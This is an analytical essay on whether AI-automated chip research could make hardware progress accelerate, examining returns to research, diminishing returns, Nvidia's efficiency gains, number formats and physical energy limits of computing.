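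New designs spread faster when the industry is growing quickly. The world's 8-bit computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so chips less than a year old provided about 60% of it. If factories stopped expanding, each new design would take longer to provide a large share of capacity.

Davidson's 2023 report accounted for this by tracking the stock of chips separately from annual production, and concluded that printing delays would slow any runaway growth in hardware. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, makes it costly to expand computing capacity quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues instead that a fixed lag of a few years would delay rapid progress but not prevent it.

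Ord agrees that progress could still accelerate, but argues that delays rule out the infinite growth that the simplest equations predict when r is above 1. Those equations treat improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, and Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Progress can reach infinity by a definite date only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. The total is finite if rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, but not if they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on.

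In the earlier example, AI systems did all chip research on a fixed budget. At r = 2, the doublings of cumulative research took 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into two years. If new chips instead arrive only once a year, and the AI systems keep running on the old ones until then, FLOP/$ is 4 times its starting level after one year, 36 times after two and 1,764 times after three. The yearly gain still grows, from 4-fold to 9-fold to 49-fold, but FLOP/$ is finite at every date.

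The yearly delay doesn't move the threshold. In the same example with r = 1, FLOP/$ doubles every year, and with r = 0.5, the yearly gain falls from 41% to 31%. Ord's argument is therefore an objection to forecasts of infinite growth, and much less of one to the claim that progress would accelerate when r is above 1. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent linking AI's capability to its rate of improvement. An r(1 − α) of 3 corresponds to 1.4 on that scale, and the threshold is 1 on both.)

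Generation times in Ord's examples range from seconds, for improving the software around an AI model, to decades, for developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips. Ord thinks progress might accelerate while AI shortens each round of improvement, then settle into fast but steady exponential growth once the rounds can't get any shorter. Growth would be steady if each round brought the same percentage gain. In the example above, the gains per round keep growing, which requires factories to turn ever larger improvements into working chips every year.

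Ord also warns against reading too much into returns measured over a limited period, because they may change later. An r above 1 in past data is evidence for acceleration, but it can't establish how long the acceleration would last.

### The 65% estimate

Davidson and colleagues give the chip technology loop a 65% chance of accelerating by itself. This figure is a judgement, not the output of a formula, and it also allows for their later cuts to r for easy gains already taken and the limits of current chips. If their best guess for r after those cuts were 2, the remaining 35% would mean they see about a one-in-three chance that this guess is too high by a factor of two or more.

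The estimate covers only what is technologically likely. It leaves out regulation, cultural resistance and any deliberate decision to slow down, so Davidson and colleagues expect the overall probability to be lower. They also treat chip technology as "virtual", meaning that better AI leads directly to better designs and physical labour is needed only when factories make the chips. A shortage of laboratory equipment would weaken their argument most at this point.

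For comparison, they give software alone about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration, and software and chip technology together about 75%. The combined figure is not much higher than 65%, partly because both loops could fail for the same reason. If research already depends mainly on things other than thinking, more capable AI would do little to speed up either loop.

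## Whether r falls as the easier improvements are used up

Davidson and colleagues double r from 3 to 6 for better-trained AI, then lower it to about 4 because they expect r to fall "as the low-hanging fruit is picked". People also use that phrase to mean only that each doubling of FLOP/$ takes more research than the last, which is true even if r never changes. The cut is justified only if r itself falls, so that the research needed grows by a larger factor with each doubling.

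### Rising costs at a constant r, and a falling r

Suppose the world has done 100 units of chip research so far. If r stays at 5, cumulative research has to double twice, to 400 units, for FLOP/$ to double ten times. That takes 300 units of new research.

Now let r fall steadily from 5 to 3 over the same ten doublings, losing 0.2 with each one. After n doublings r is 5 − 0.2n, and the number of times cumulative research has to double is

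∫₀¹⁰ dn / (5 − 0.2n) = 5·ln(5/3) = 2.55

Cumulative research then has to reach 587 units, so the ten doublings take 487 units of new research.

| r | Research for the first doubling | Research for the tenth | Research for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 throughout | 15 | 52 | 300 |
| Falling from 5 to 3 | 15 | 118 | 487 |
| 3 throughout | 26 | 208 | 908 |

The easier improvements are used up first whether r is constant or falling. Even at a constant r of 5, the tenth doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about three and a half times as much research as the first. If r falls to 3, it takes nearly eight times as much. If cumulative research grew at 5.4% a year, the ten doublings would take 26 years at a constant r of 5 and 33 years if r falls. The early doublings take almost the same amount of research in both cases, so a falling r is hard to distinguish from a constant one with only a few years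 of data.

### Does the cut from 6 to 4 count the same thing twice?

Lowering r would count the same effect twice if the only reason were that researchers find the easy improvements first, because an r of 5 already includes that. Davidson defends the cut in the *Takeoff speeds report* by arguing that returns to hardware research diminish "increasingly steeply", so in principle it accounts for something that a constant r leaves out. His simulation lowers r as FLOP/$ rises and takes it towards zero near the physical limits. He describes this as a conservative adjustment on top of extrapolating the past.

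Two other kinds of double counting are harder to rule out. First, the starting value of about 5 comes from GPUs sold between 2006 and 2022, and it is already below the 6.7 that Davidson found for 1970–2018. It therefore reflects any fall in r before the GPU period, and the cut for used-up easy improvements should cover only later falls. Second, the 2025 note makes a separate cut for the limits of current chips. In Davidson's 2023 model, r falls because chips approach physical limits, so the note's two cuts may partly have the same cause.

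Davidson and colleagues write that r falls "perhaps" to about 4, but they give no calculation for the size of the cut. If the whole reduction of a third applies to the returns on FLOP/$, those returns fall from 5 to 3.3.

Past data give a rough idea of how fast r falls. Davidson estimates that r was 7.1 for 1970–2008 and afterwards either 4.3, using his general series, or 5.2, using his GPU series. FLOP/$ doubled 18 or 19 times between the midpoints of the earlier and later periods, so r fell by 0.10 to 0.15 per doubling. At that rate, r would take another 11 to 17 doublings to fall from 5 to 3.3, and FLOP/$ would then be at least 2,000 times as high. At 28% growth a year, FLOP/$ has doubled about five times since 2014, the midpoint of the GPU data, which would have lowered r by only 0.5 to 0.8.

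Cutting r by a third therefore looks too large for the start of a feedback loop that begins soon, but reasonable once the loop has run for many doublings. This calculation assumes that r did decline and that the decline was gradual.

### What happened after 2008

FLOP/$ grew 61% a year before 2008 and 23% a year over the following decade. Slower growth in cumulative research explains more than half of this 38-point slowdown. Had r stayed at 7.1, research growth of 5.4% a year would have raised FLOP/$ by 38% a year, 23 points less than before 2008. That leaves 15 points for a lower r to explain, or only 10 if the later growth rate was 28%, the figure for GPUs.

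The best-documented candidate for the rest is the end of Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. For decades, smaller transistors used proportionally less power. The power that a transistor uses for switching is roughly

P = C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of its old value, and capacitance and voltage shrink with it. The transistor can then switch 1.4 times as often, and its power falls to about half. It also takes up half the area. A chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and does 2.8 times the work for the same power.

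In the 2000s, engineers became unable to lower the voltage much further, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak too much current when they are off. If the voltage and switching rate stay fixed, the same shrink lowers a transistor's power only to 0.7 times its old value. A chip with a fixed power limit then gains a factor of 1.4 per generation, or half a doubling instead of one and a half. If each generation took as much research as before, r would fall by two thirds. The measured fall was smaller, partly because chips began to draw more power and partly because FLOP/$ depends much more on a chip's price than on the cost of its electricity.

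In slides for his January 2026 talk *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy puts the end of both Moore's law and Dennard scaling at around 2012, after which CPU speeds levelled off. Other accounts date the end of Dennard scaling to the mid-2000s. Either date could explain a lower r after 2008.

But Dennard scaling could end only once. If its end explains the drop, r fell once and may not have fallen since. Most of the GPU data come from after that fall, so an estimate of 5.2 would not need to be cut further to account for it. The pessimistic reading is that more such falls will follow. Hennessy's slides point to one already under way: SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, is shrinking more slowly than the circuits that do the calculating.

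Weaker competition could also have lowered the measured r without making research less productive. If chip designers' gross margins rose from 60% to 75% over ten years, annual growth in FLOP/$ would be 4.7 percentage points lower. With research growing 5.4% a year, this would reduce r by about 0.9, a third of the drop from 7.1 to 4.3. This example shows how large the effect could be, not that margins rose that much between 2008 and 2018. Margins also can't rise indefinitely, so they would eventually stop lowering r.

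How performance is measured matters even more. The GPU series counts only 32-bit arithmetic. If it also counted the switch to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, g would be 42% and r would be 7.8, higher than before 2008. Whether r fell therefore depends on whether one counts the gains from new number formats and specialized circuits.

The later period is also short enough for chance to matter, and the estimate of 4.3 depends heavily on one uncertain value of FLOP/$ for 2008. Estimates of r from GPU data are also unstable. Coyle and Hampton's growth rates imply an r of 6.1 before the start of 2015 and 3.5 after it, if research grew at 5.4% throughout, and the data on AI chips from 2023 to 2025 suggest 6 to 7. These jumps probably reflect the timing of chip generations and what each series counts more than a steady decline. The evidence that r is lower than it was before 2008 is moderately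 good, but the evidence that it is still falling is weak.

### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Another approach is to ask whether engineers could repeat the gains of the past decade. The most useful breakdown of those gains comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally 2023) compares the peak speeds of Nvidia's chips for running AI models, from about 4 trillion operations a second for the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally 2024) adds the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

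| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Doublings up to the B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 times | 32 times | 5.0 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 12.5 times | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times | 1.6 |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 2 times | 1.0 |
| Two pieces of silicon in one chip | none | 2 times | 1.0 |
| All together | 1,000 times | 4,800 times | 12.2 |

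Dally rounds the last total to 5,000. He gave the same total and much the same explanation in a lecture in Singapore in May (Dally 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*).

The manufacturing process contributed surprisingly little. Dally attributes a threefold gain in performance per watt to Nvidia's move from a 28-nanometre process to a 4-nanometre one. He regards those names, which differ by a factor of seven, as partly made up. The spacing of the chip's metal wires, which he considers a more meaningful measure, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

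Complex instructions save energy by spreading a fixed overhead over more arithmetic. By Dally's figures, which he adjusts to an older 45-nanometre process, fetching and decoding one instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). One 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so less than 5% of the energy goes into arithmetic. The tensor cores that Nvidia introduced in 2017 do 128 operations with one instruction, using 110 picojoules plus the same 30 picojoules of overhead. According to the 2026 lecture, overhead is down to about 11% of the energy on current chips. Removing it altogether would add less than a fifth of a doubling to the 3.6 doublings that complex instructions have already supplied.

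Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. To use it, engineers set two out of every four of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) to zero, then retrain the rest to recover the lost accuracy. The factor of two therefore applies only to models prepared this way.

These gains are per chip, not per dollar or per joule. Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed, so a chip now draws about four times as much power. Putting two pieces of silicon in one chip does little for FLOP/$ unless the price rises less than the speed. The split between causes also depends partly on how the gains are counted. The Next Platform, a trade publication, credits shorter formats with a factor of 4 and architecture with a factor of 100 for the same thousandfold gain. The difference is probably because a 32-bit number is four times as long as an 8-bit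 one but takes about sixteen times as much energy to multiply.

Davidson's estimate of 5.2 for r leaves out most of the thousandfold gain. It is based on GPU performance in 32-bit arithmetic, in which the H100 is only about 17 times as fast as the K20X. The remaining factor of about 60 came from shorter number formats, complex instructions and sparsity. If those sources are used up, that is a good reason not to rely on an r of 7.8, but it doesn't justify lowering the estimate of 5.2.

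### Why number formats run out

A chip multiplies two binary numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the numbers' length. Dally's slides give 3.1 picojoules for multiplying 32-bit whole numbers and 0.2 for 8-bit ones, which is close to the sixteenfold difference expected when the numbers are four times as long. In his total of 32, going from 32 to 16 bits and from 16 to 8 each contribute a factor of 4, but going from 8 to 4 contributes only a factor of 2.

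From 4 bits, the length of a number can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number 4, and a 1-bit number 2, so rounding errors become large. The Next Platform quotes Dally as saying that accuracy drops "precipitously" if chips simply switch from 8 bits to 4.

Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, reduces the error from having only 16 possible values in two ways. It treats rare extreme numbers as if they were smaller, which leaves more of the 16 values for the range where most numbers lie. It also stores an 8-bit scale factor with each block of 16 numbers, to stretch or shrink that range. This adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits. With the same overhead, a 2-bit format would take 2.5 bits and a 1-bit format 1.5, so going from 4 bits to 1 would reduce storage by a factor of three instead of four.

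Even at 4 bits, training produces a worse model than at 16 bits. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 430 million parameters on 12.8 billion tokens (pieces of text) using different number formats. With the best 4-bit recipe overall, the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 1.07% higher than with 16-bit numbers. In earlier formulas, this penalty was equivalent to having a smaller model or less data, so developers could make up for it by scaling up. Kim and colleagues argue that part of the penalty remains however much developers scale up.

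They illustrate this with a single weight whose ideal value is ¼ but which the computer has to round to a whole number. The best choice is 0, but training pushes the weight up whenever it rounds to 0, and pushes it down three times as hard whenever it rounds to 1. The weight therefore spends about a quarter of its time at 1, and its average squared error is three times the best possible, however long training lasts. When Kim and colleagues include such errors in their formula, the best precision rises with the training budget, which is evidence against the idea that ever larger models will tolerate ever shorter numbers. However, their largest model had only 0.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

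The evidence is more encouraging for running models. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared three models whose weights take up about the same amount of memory: 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. The 1-bit model did best on tasks that involve generating text. This helps when memory access limits a chip's speed. But the 1-bit model does almost eight times as many multiplications per token as the smallest one, and part of its training still used full precision. The result supports storing weights in 1 bit, though it provides little evidence about whether chips could do all their arithmetic with such short numbers.

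Dally thinks number formats can go "quite a bit less than four bits", and that clever coding could even store a value in less than one bit on average. In the same lecture he said that some of the easy gains are gone and that the next step after 4 bits will be harder, but he still saw room for "a bunch of doublings". In 2024 he expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make chips about ten times more efficient, which is 3.3 doublings, compared with 10.3 in the previous twelve years. Much of that gain may be within reach, since an experimental Nvidia chip has done 96 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about ten times the H100's figure for 8-bit operations. Hennessy is more pessimistic, and his slides describe the first decade of specialized chips as nearly over, with "Easy gains largely harvested".

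In the pessimistic case, only the manufacturing process keeps improving. Process improvements doubled efficiency 1.6 times in twelve years, while cumulative research, growing at 5.4% a year, doubled 0.94 times. That gives an exponent of 1.7 for FLOP/J. Counting only the 60% of research that is cognitive work lowers it to 1.0, the threshold for acceleration. Doubling the result to account for better-trained AI, as Davidson and colleagues do, raises it to 2. This estimate is probably too low for FLOP/$, because it leaves out reductions in the cost of chips. It also divides the gains from the process alone by all chip research, much of which went into design.

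### Thorstad's argument, and the record of new technologies

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the broadest case for pessimism in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are warier and live deeper. He notes that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. For chips, he cites the eighteenfold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it. He adds that even a mild decline becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

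He is probably right that AI would not escape diminishing returns. But a constant r of about 5 would produce the eighteenfold fall, so the fall is not evidence that r declines. The point about many rounds also omits that better chips let more AI systems do the research. With r at 3, which counts only thinking, the next doubling of FLOP/$ after ten doublings takes about ten times as much thinking, but a fixed budget can then run about a thousand times as many AI systems. The thinking needed grows faster than the number of AI systems only if r is below 1.

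Thorstad's objection to local evidence is harder to answer. He argues that high returns at one moment do not show that returns stay high. He is responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who supported the idea of self-improving AI with the example of Alan Turing, who was a somewhat better designer than most people but achieved vastly more. Thorstad compares this reasoning to a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

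FLOP/$ doubled about 37 times between 1970 and 2018, so the evidence for chips is much broader than Chalmers's single example. Extrapolating over another five or ten doublings is therefore reasonable, but extrapolating over another thirty is much less so, especially as Davidson's estimates of r are lower for the later years.

One argument against a falling r is that new technologies have repeatedly restored progress. In Nordhaus's figures, growth in computing per dollar fell to 22% a year in the decade from 1975 and then rose to 74% a year in the next, so the slow decade was not a sign that improvements were running out. When progress in CPUs slowed, much of the heavy computing moved to GPUs, which later gained tensor cores. Davidson suggests that progress could be faster with whatever replaces today's chips.

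This reply can also lead a forecaster to count the same gains twice. The r of 6.7 for 1970–2018 already includes the gains from every new technology that arrived in that period, so a forecaster who starts from it can't add a bonus for the next one. The reply is therefore a better argument against lowering r than for raising it. It also depends on a successor to current chips being ready in time. In his 2026 lecture, Dally dismissed non-silicon computing as not yet competitive and said he saw diminishing returns from future manufacturing processes. If a successor arrives only after the gains from current chips have run out, r could drop below 1 for some years and then recover, and an AI-run loop would slow down before it sped up.

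## How much room physics leaves current chips

Davidson and colleagues do not quantify their last reduction to r, which is for the limits that experts see in current chips. They link to two papers to support it. One is Shalf's *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law* (2020). The other is almost certainly Theis and Wong's *The End of Moore's Law* (2017), though the link gives only an IEEE document number. Both papers are about transistors no longer shrinking steadily, which is a narrower claim than computing no longer getting cheaper.

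### What the experts say is ending

John Shalf, a computer scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, treats Moore's law as a rule about economics as well as engineering, because for decades chipmakers doubled performance about every two years without raising a chip's cost, power or area. He expected these gains to flatten by 2025, as the critical parts of a transistor approached a dozen silicon atoms across. The chip industry's own forecasters came to agree. Their 2013 roadmap had transistors shrinking into the 2030s, but the 2015 edition had the shrinking end in 2021, and the group then disbanded.

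Shalf also worried about wires. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, but a wire of a given length takes about as much energy as before. Moving two numbers 2 millimetres across a chip already uses more energy than calculating with them, so better arithmetic circuits alone would save less and less.

For the 2020s, Shalf saw no hardware option except specialized chips and better packaging. A new kind of transistor takes about ten years to go from lab to factory, and nobody had demonstrated a clear replacement for CMOS, the silicon technology in nearly all of today's processors. After the 2020s, he hoped for stacked transistors and new materials. He expected quantum and brain-inspired computers to do new things rather than replace digital chips. He warned that GPUs had given a one-time jump in performance, not a new exponential trend.

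Theis and Wong are more hopeful. IEEE Computer Society's *The End of Moore's Law* (2017), the publisher's notice of their paper, describes a "new era" in which research moves from miniaturization to new devices, new ways of combining chips, and new computer designs. Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* reports that Theis and Paul Solomon had earlier argued that supply voltages were stuck at about 1 volt and that only a transistor with different physics could lower them decisively.

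Transistors designed for much lower voltages would save energy but leak too much current when off. At room temperature, lowering the voltage by 60 millivolts cuts the current through an ordinary transistor by at most a factor of ten, so a very low supply voltage leaves little difference between the on and off currents. Engineers call this limit the Boltzmann tyranny. In *Nanoscale Makes a Power Play* (Communications of the ACM), the engineer Gerhard Klimeck calls it "nearly impossible" to reduce the voltage further.

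### An energy ceiling for CMOS

None of these arguments says how much better chips could get. Ho and colleagues tried to calculate that in 2023 by adding up the least energy that a CMOS chip could use for one operation. They count two losses, one from switching transistors and one from charging wires:

E = Q·N + C·L·N·V²

Q is the energy lost per transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is the length of wire charged per switch, and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues assume that each switch charges at least one wire, so they use the same range of N for both terms. They leave out leakage because modern designs have made it small.

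To get N, they start from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at once, so the minimum is 30 switches. They set the upper end at 3,000 because real chips also need control circuits. For Q, they start from the least energy physics allows for erasing a bit, then multiply it by 10 to 100 so that heat does not flip bits at random.

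| Quantity | Best case | Middle | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10^−20 J | 1.7 × 10^−19 J | 10^−18 J |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, C | 20 pF/m | 63 pF/m | 200 pF/m |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 nm | 49 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 V | 0.24 V | 0.6 V |

The middle column is the geometric mean of the other two. With those values, transistors and wires each lose a little over 5 × 10^−17 joules per operation, which allows about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges and got a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15. Their figure is lower because in most combinations one of the two losses is well above its middle value, and the larger loss makes up most of the total.

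The ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule is for 4-bit numbers. By the square rule for multiplication, a 16-bit operation takes about 4² = 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the 16-bit ceiling is about 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. That is about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12 for 16-bit numbers. Without the adjustment for bit width, the ratio would be about 3,300.

This is a median with large uncertainty. Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times in their summary.

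The room for improvement also depends on the number format used for the comparison, because real chips don't follow the square rule. The H100 does only twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while the rule predicts four times as many. Measured in 8-bit operations, it therefore has about 400-fold room for improvement. Nvidia's experimental chip, which does 96 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, is already within a factor of 50 of the ceiling. A test chip can leave out much of what a product needs, but this result suggests that designers could achieve a good part of the remaining improvement without smaller transistors.

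Chips released since the H100 have used some of this room. If FLOP/J had kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it did for earlier GPUs, it would have risen 2.8-fold in the four years since the H100's release in 2022. Dally's breakdown of the B200's advantages over the H100 suggests a smaller gain of about 1.2-fold, because only the better manufacturing process saves energy at a fixed precision. These two estimates leave room for a further 70-fold to 170-fold improvement, or six to seven and a half doublings.

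Memory could keep real systems well short of the ceiling. Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, but they also report that reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, more than 20,000 times the energy of a 4-bit operation at the ceiling. Unless memory improved too, a chip would have to reuse each bit tens of thousands of times before arithmetic used most of its energy.

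### Transistor sizes, forecast and planned

A year before that study, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* used transistor size to estimate how much room for improvement remained. It drew on data for 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores, the units that work in parallel, explained nearly all progress in GPU speed. It then assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and that a core would always need some minimum number of transistors.

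In the model's median case, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and designers run out of ways to add cores in 2033. GPU performance plateaus between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI converts this to 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP/$, but those numbers match the total FLOP one such chip would perform in three years, without dividing by its price. At $30,000 a chip, the result would be roughly 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/$. The model leaves out tensor cores and stacked transistors.

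Its main weakness is that it measures transistor size by the name of the manufacturing process. Names such as "3-nanometre" once described a real dimension, but Semiconductor Engineering's *5/3nm Wars Begin* calls them "little more than marketing terms". *The future transistors* (Cao, Bu and colleagues, 2023) puts the physical length of a transistor's gate, the part that turns the current on and off, at just under 20 nanometres. Epoch AI defended its choice on the grounds that names and dimensions had moved together in the past, but they no longer do. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* reports that IBM announced a "0.7nm" process in June 2026. The names have therefore already reached Epoch AI's limit, while the transistors are still much larger.

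The Belgian research centre imec, which works with TSMC, Intel and most other large chip companies, publishes a roadmap that includes physical dimensions. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the distance between neighbouring gates and the height of a standard cell, the small block of transistors designers use to build circuits. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of the area a piece of logic takes up.

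| Process | Expected | Gate spacing | Cell height | Logic density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

Under imec's roadmap, density more than triples in twelve years, growing about 10% a year and doubling every seven years. It grew 50% a year between 1998 and 2010, according to an imec chart described in Wccftech's *Sub-1nm Process Node Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*. Smaller gate spacing contributes only a factor of 1.2 to the planned gain, and shorter cells contribute the rest. From 2033, imec expects to shorten cells mainly by stacking CMOS's two kinds of transistor on top of each other, a design called CFET. Intel's experiments with CFETs have shrunk logic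 circuits by 30% to 50%, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*.

TSMC's plans are consistent with this. TechNode's *TSMC to begin production of next-gen A14 1.4nm process in 2028* (2025) reports that the A14 process should enter production in 2028, use up to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, and fit over 20% more logic in the same area. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists two more processes for 2029, A13, which is a version of A14 that takes up 6% less area, and A12, which is for data-centre chips. TSMC has also delayed volume production of A16, its first process to deliver power through the back of the chip, from 2026 to 2027.

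A 30% cut in power raises FLOP/J by 43%. With about three years between generations, FLOP/J grows 12% a year, less than half the past trend for GPUs. This slowdown has come while chips are still 70-fold to 170-fold below the energy ceiling. If every later generation brought the same gain, manufacturing improvements alone would take 35 to 45 years to close that gap.

However, the ceiling may be too high, judging by imec's dimensions. Ho and colleagues assume that wires shorten in proportion to gate spacing, and their middle wire length of 49 nanometres corresponds to gates about 10 nanometres apart. Imec plans nothing closer than 39 nanometres before 2039. The worst-case values in the table are 190 nanometres of wire per switch, which matches a gate spacing of 38 nanometres, and 0.6 volts, but both come from the industry's own 2022 projections. If wire length and voltage never fall below these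 values, and the other inputs are in the middle of their ranges, the ceiling drops from about 200 times the H100 to about 30 times. Chips released since the H100 may already have used a factor of 1.2 to 2.8 of that.

A lower voltage would help most, but it makes transistors switch more slowly. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) cites circuits that might use a hundredth of the energy if they ran at very low voltages and lower speeds. This would greatly improve FLOP/J but could reduce FLOP/$, since a buyer would need more chips to do the same work.

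### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release at least kT·ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule allows at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. An experiment confirmed the principle in 2012. The limit applies to any technology that erases information, including any successor to CMOS.

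Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit to estimate how energy-efficient chips could become beyond the current paradigm. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought allows a little more for intermediate steps and rounds to 10 erasures per FLOP. Dividing 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by 10 gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, which is about 3 million times, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, above today's level of about 10^13 FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues estimate that about two of those orders of magnitude are possible within the current paradigm. The rest would require a different paradigm.

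Ten erasures per FLOP is very few for an ordinary circuit. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe begins with 16 logic gates, one for each pair of bits, and an 8-bit version would need 64 such gates. If the circuit also erased each of their results, it would erase more than 70 bits per operation, and the room for improvement would shrink from 6.5 to about 5.6 orders of magnitude. Only a circuit that cleaned up its intermediate results without erasing them could get close to Forethought's figure.

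Two factors explain most of the gap between Landauer's limit and the CMOS ceiling. In the middle of Ho and colleagues' range, one switch uses 60 times Landauer's minimum energy, because heat would otherwise flip stored bits at random. One 4-bit operation also takes about 300 switches, although it loses only about 4 bits of information. A successor to CMOS would need reliable bits too, so it could not avoid all of this extra energy use. Shalf's long-term goal is one attojoule (10^−18 joules) per operation, which is about 200 times more efficient than the CMOS ceiling but still well short of Landauer's limit.

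### Reversible computing and other successors

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. An ordinary logic gate erases some whenever its inputs can't be worked out from its output. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so the limit would not set a minimum energy per step. To benefit from this, engineers would also have to recover the electrical energy stored in transistors and wires, which today's chips turn into heat at every switch. One method, adiabatic switching, raises and lowers voltages gradually so that less energy is lost.

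Progress towards practical reversible computers has been slow. Markov described superconducting circuits that used less energy than Landauer's limit at 4 degrees above absolute zero, but called them "highly exotic" and found no sign that they could work at a large scale. He also noted that reversible logic does not reduce the 30% to 60% of a conventional chip's energy that goes into wires and the circuits that boost their signals. In 2023 Ho and colleagues still considered adiabatic switching very hard to achieve in digital CMOS, and left it out of their bound. Imec's plans to 2038 rely instead on new transistor shapes, packaging and power delivery.

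Low speed would also reduce the FLOP/$ of reversible chips. A reversible chip that used no electricity but cost as much as an H100 and ran half as fast would have twice the hardware cost per FLOP over the same lifetime, and its FLOP/$ would be about 45% lower. Reversible computing would therefore be most valuable if power were scarce or chips had become very cheap.

Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* reviews other candidates. Optical switches can be far faster than transistors, but their light channels must be hundreds of nanometres wide, so a chip can hold far fewer switches. Memristors, whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through them, could be smaller than transistors but remain unproven. By Shalf's ten-year rule, a device demonstrated in a laboratory today would reach factories in the mid-2030s. That may be too late for an AI-run feedback loop that starts before then,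 unless AI also shortens the ten years.

Stacking circuits in many layers is closer to production and shortens wires, but the benefit is limited. Markov cites a result that, if signals travel at a finite speed, the least time for a large parallel computation falls from t on a flat chip to t^(3/4) in three dimensions, and reaching that bound would require an unlimited number of layers. Heat is a more immediate obstacle, because the inner layers are harder to cool.

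### How far to defer

Forecasts of the end of Moore's law have often got the date wrong. The 2015 roadmap put the end at 2021. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) then reported a new industry estimate that gate spacing, wire spacing and cell height would stop shrinking around 2024. Imec now plans to reduce cell height until 2038. According to Communications of the ACM, the engineers Thomas Conte and Paolo Gargini wrote in 2015 that heat had slowed progress in computing performance to "a snail's pace". Performance per dollar then rose 37-fold between Nvidia's P100 (2016) and its GB300 (2025), by a measure that includes tensor cores.

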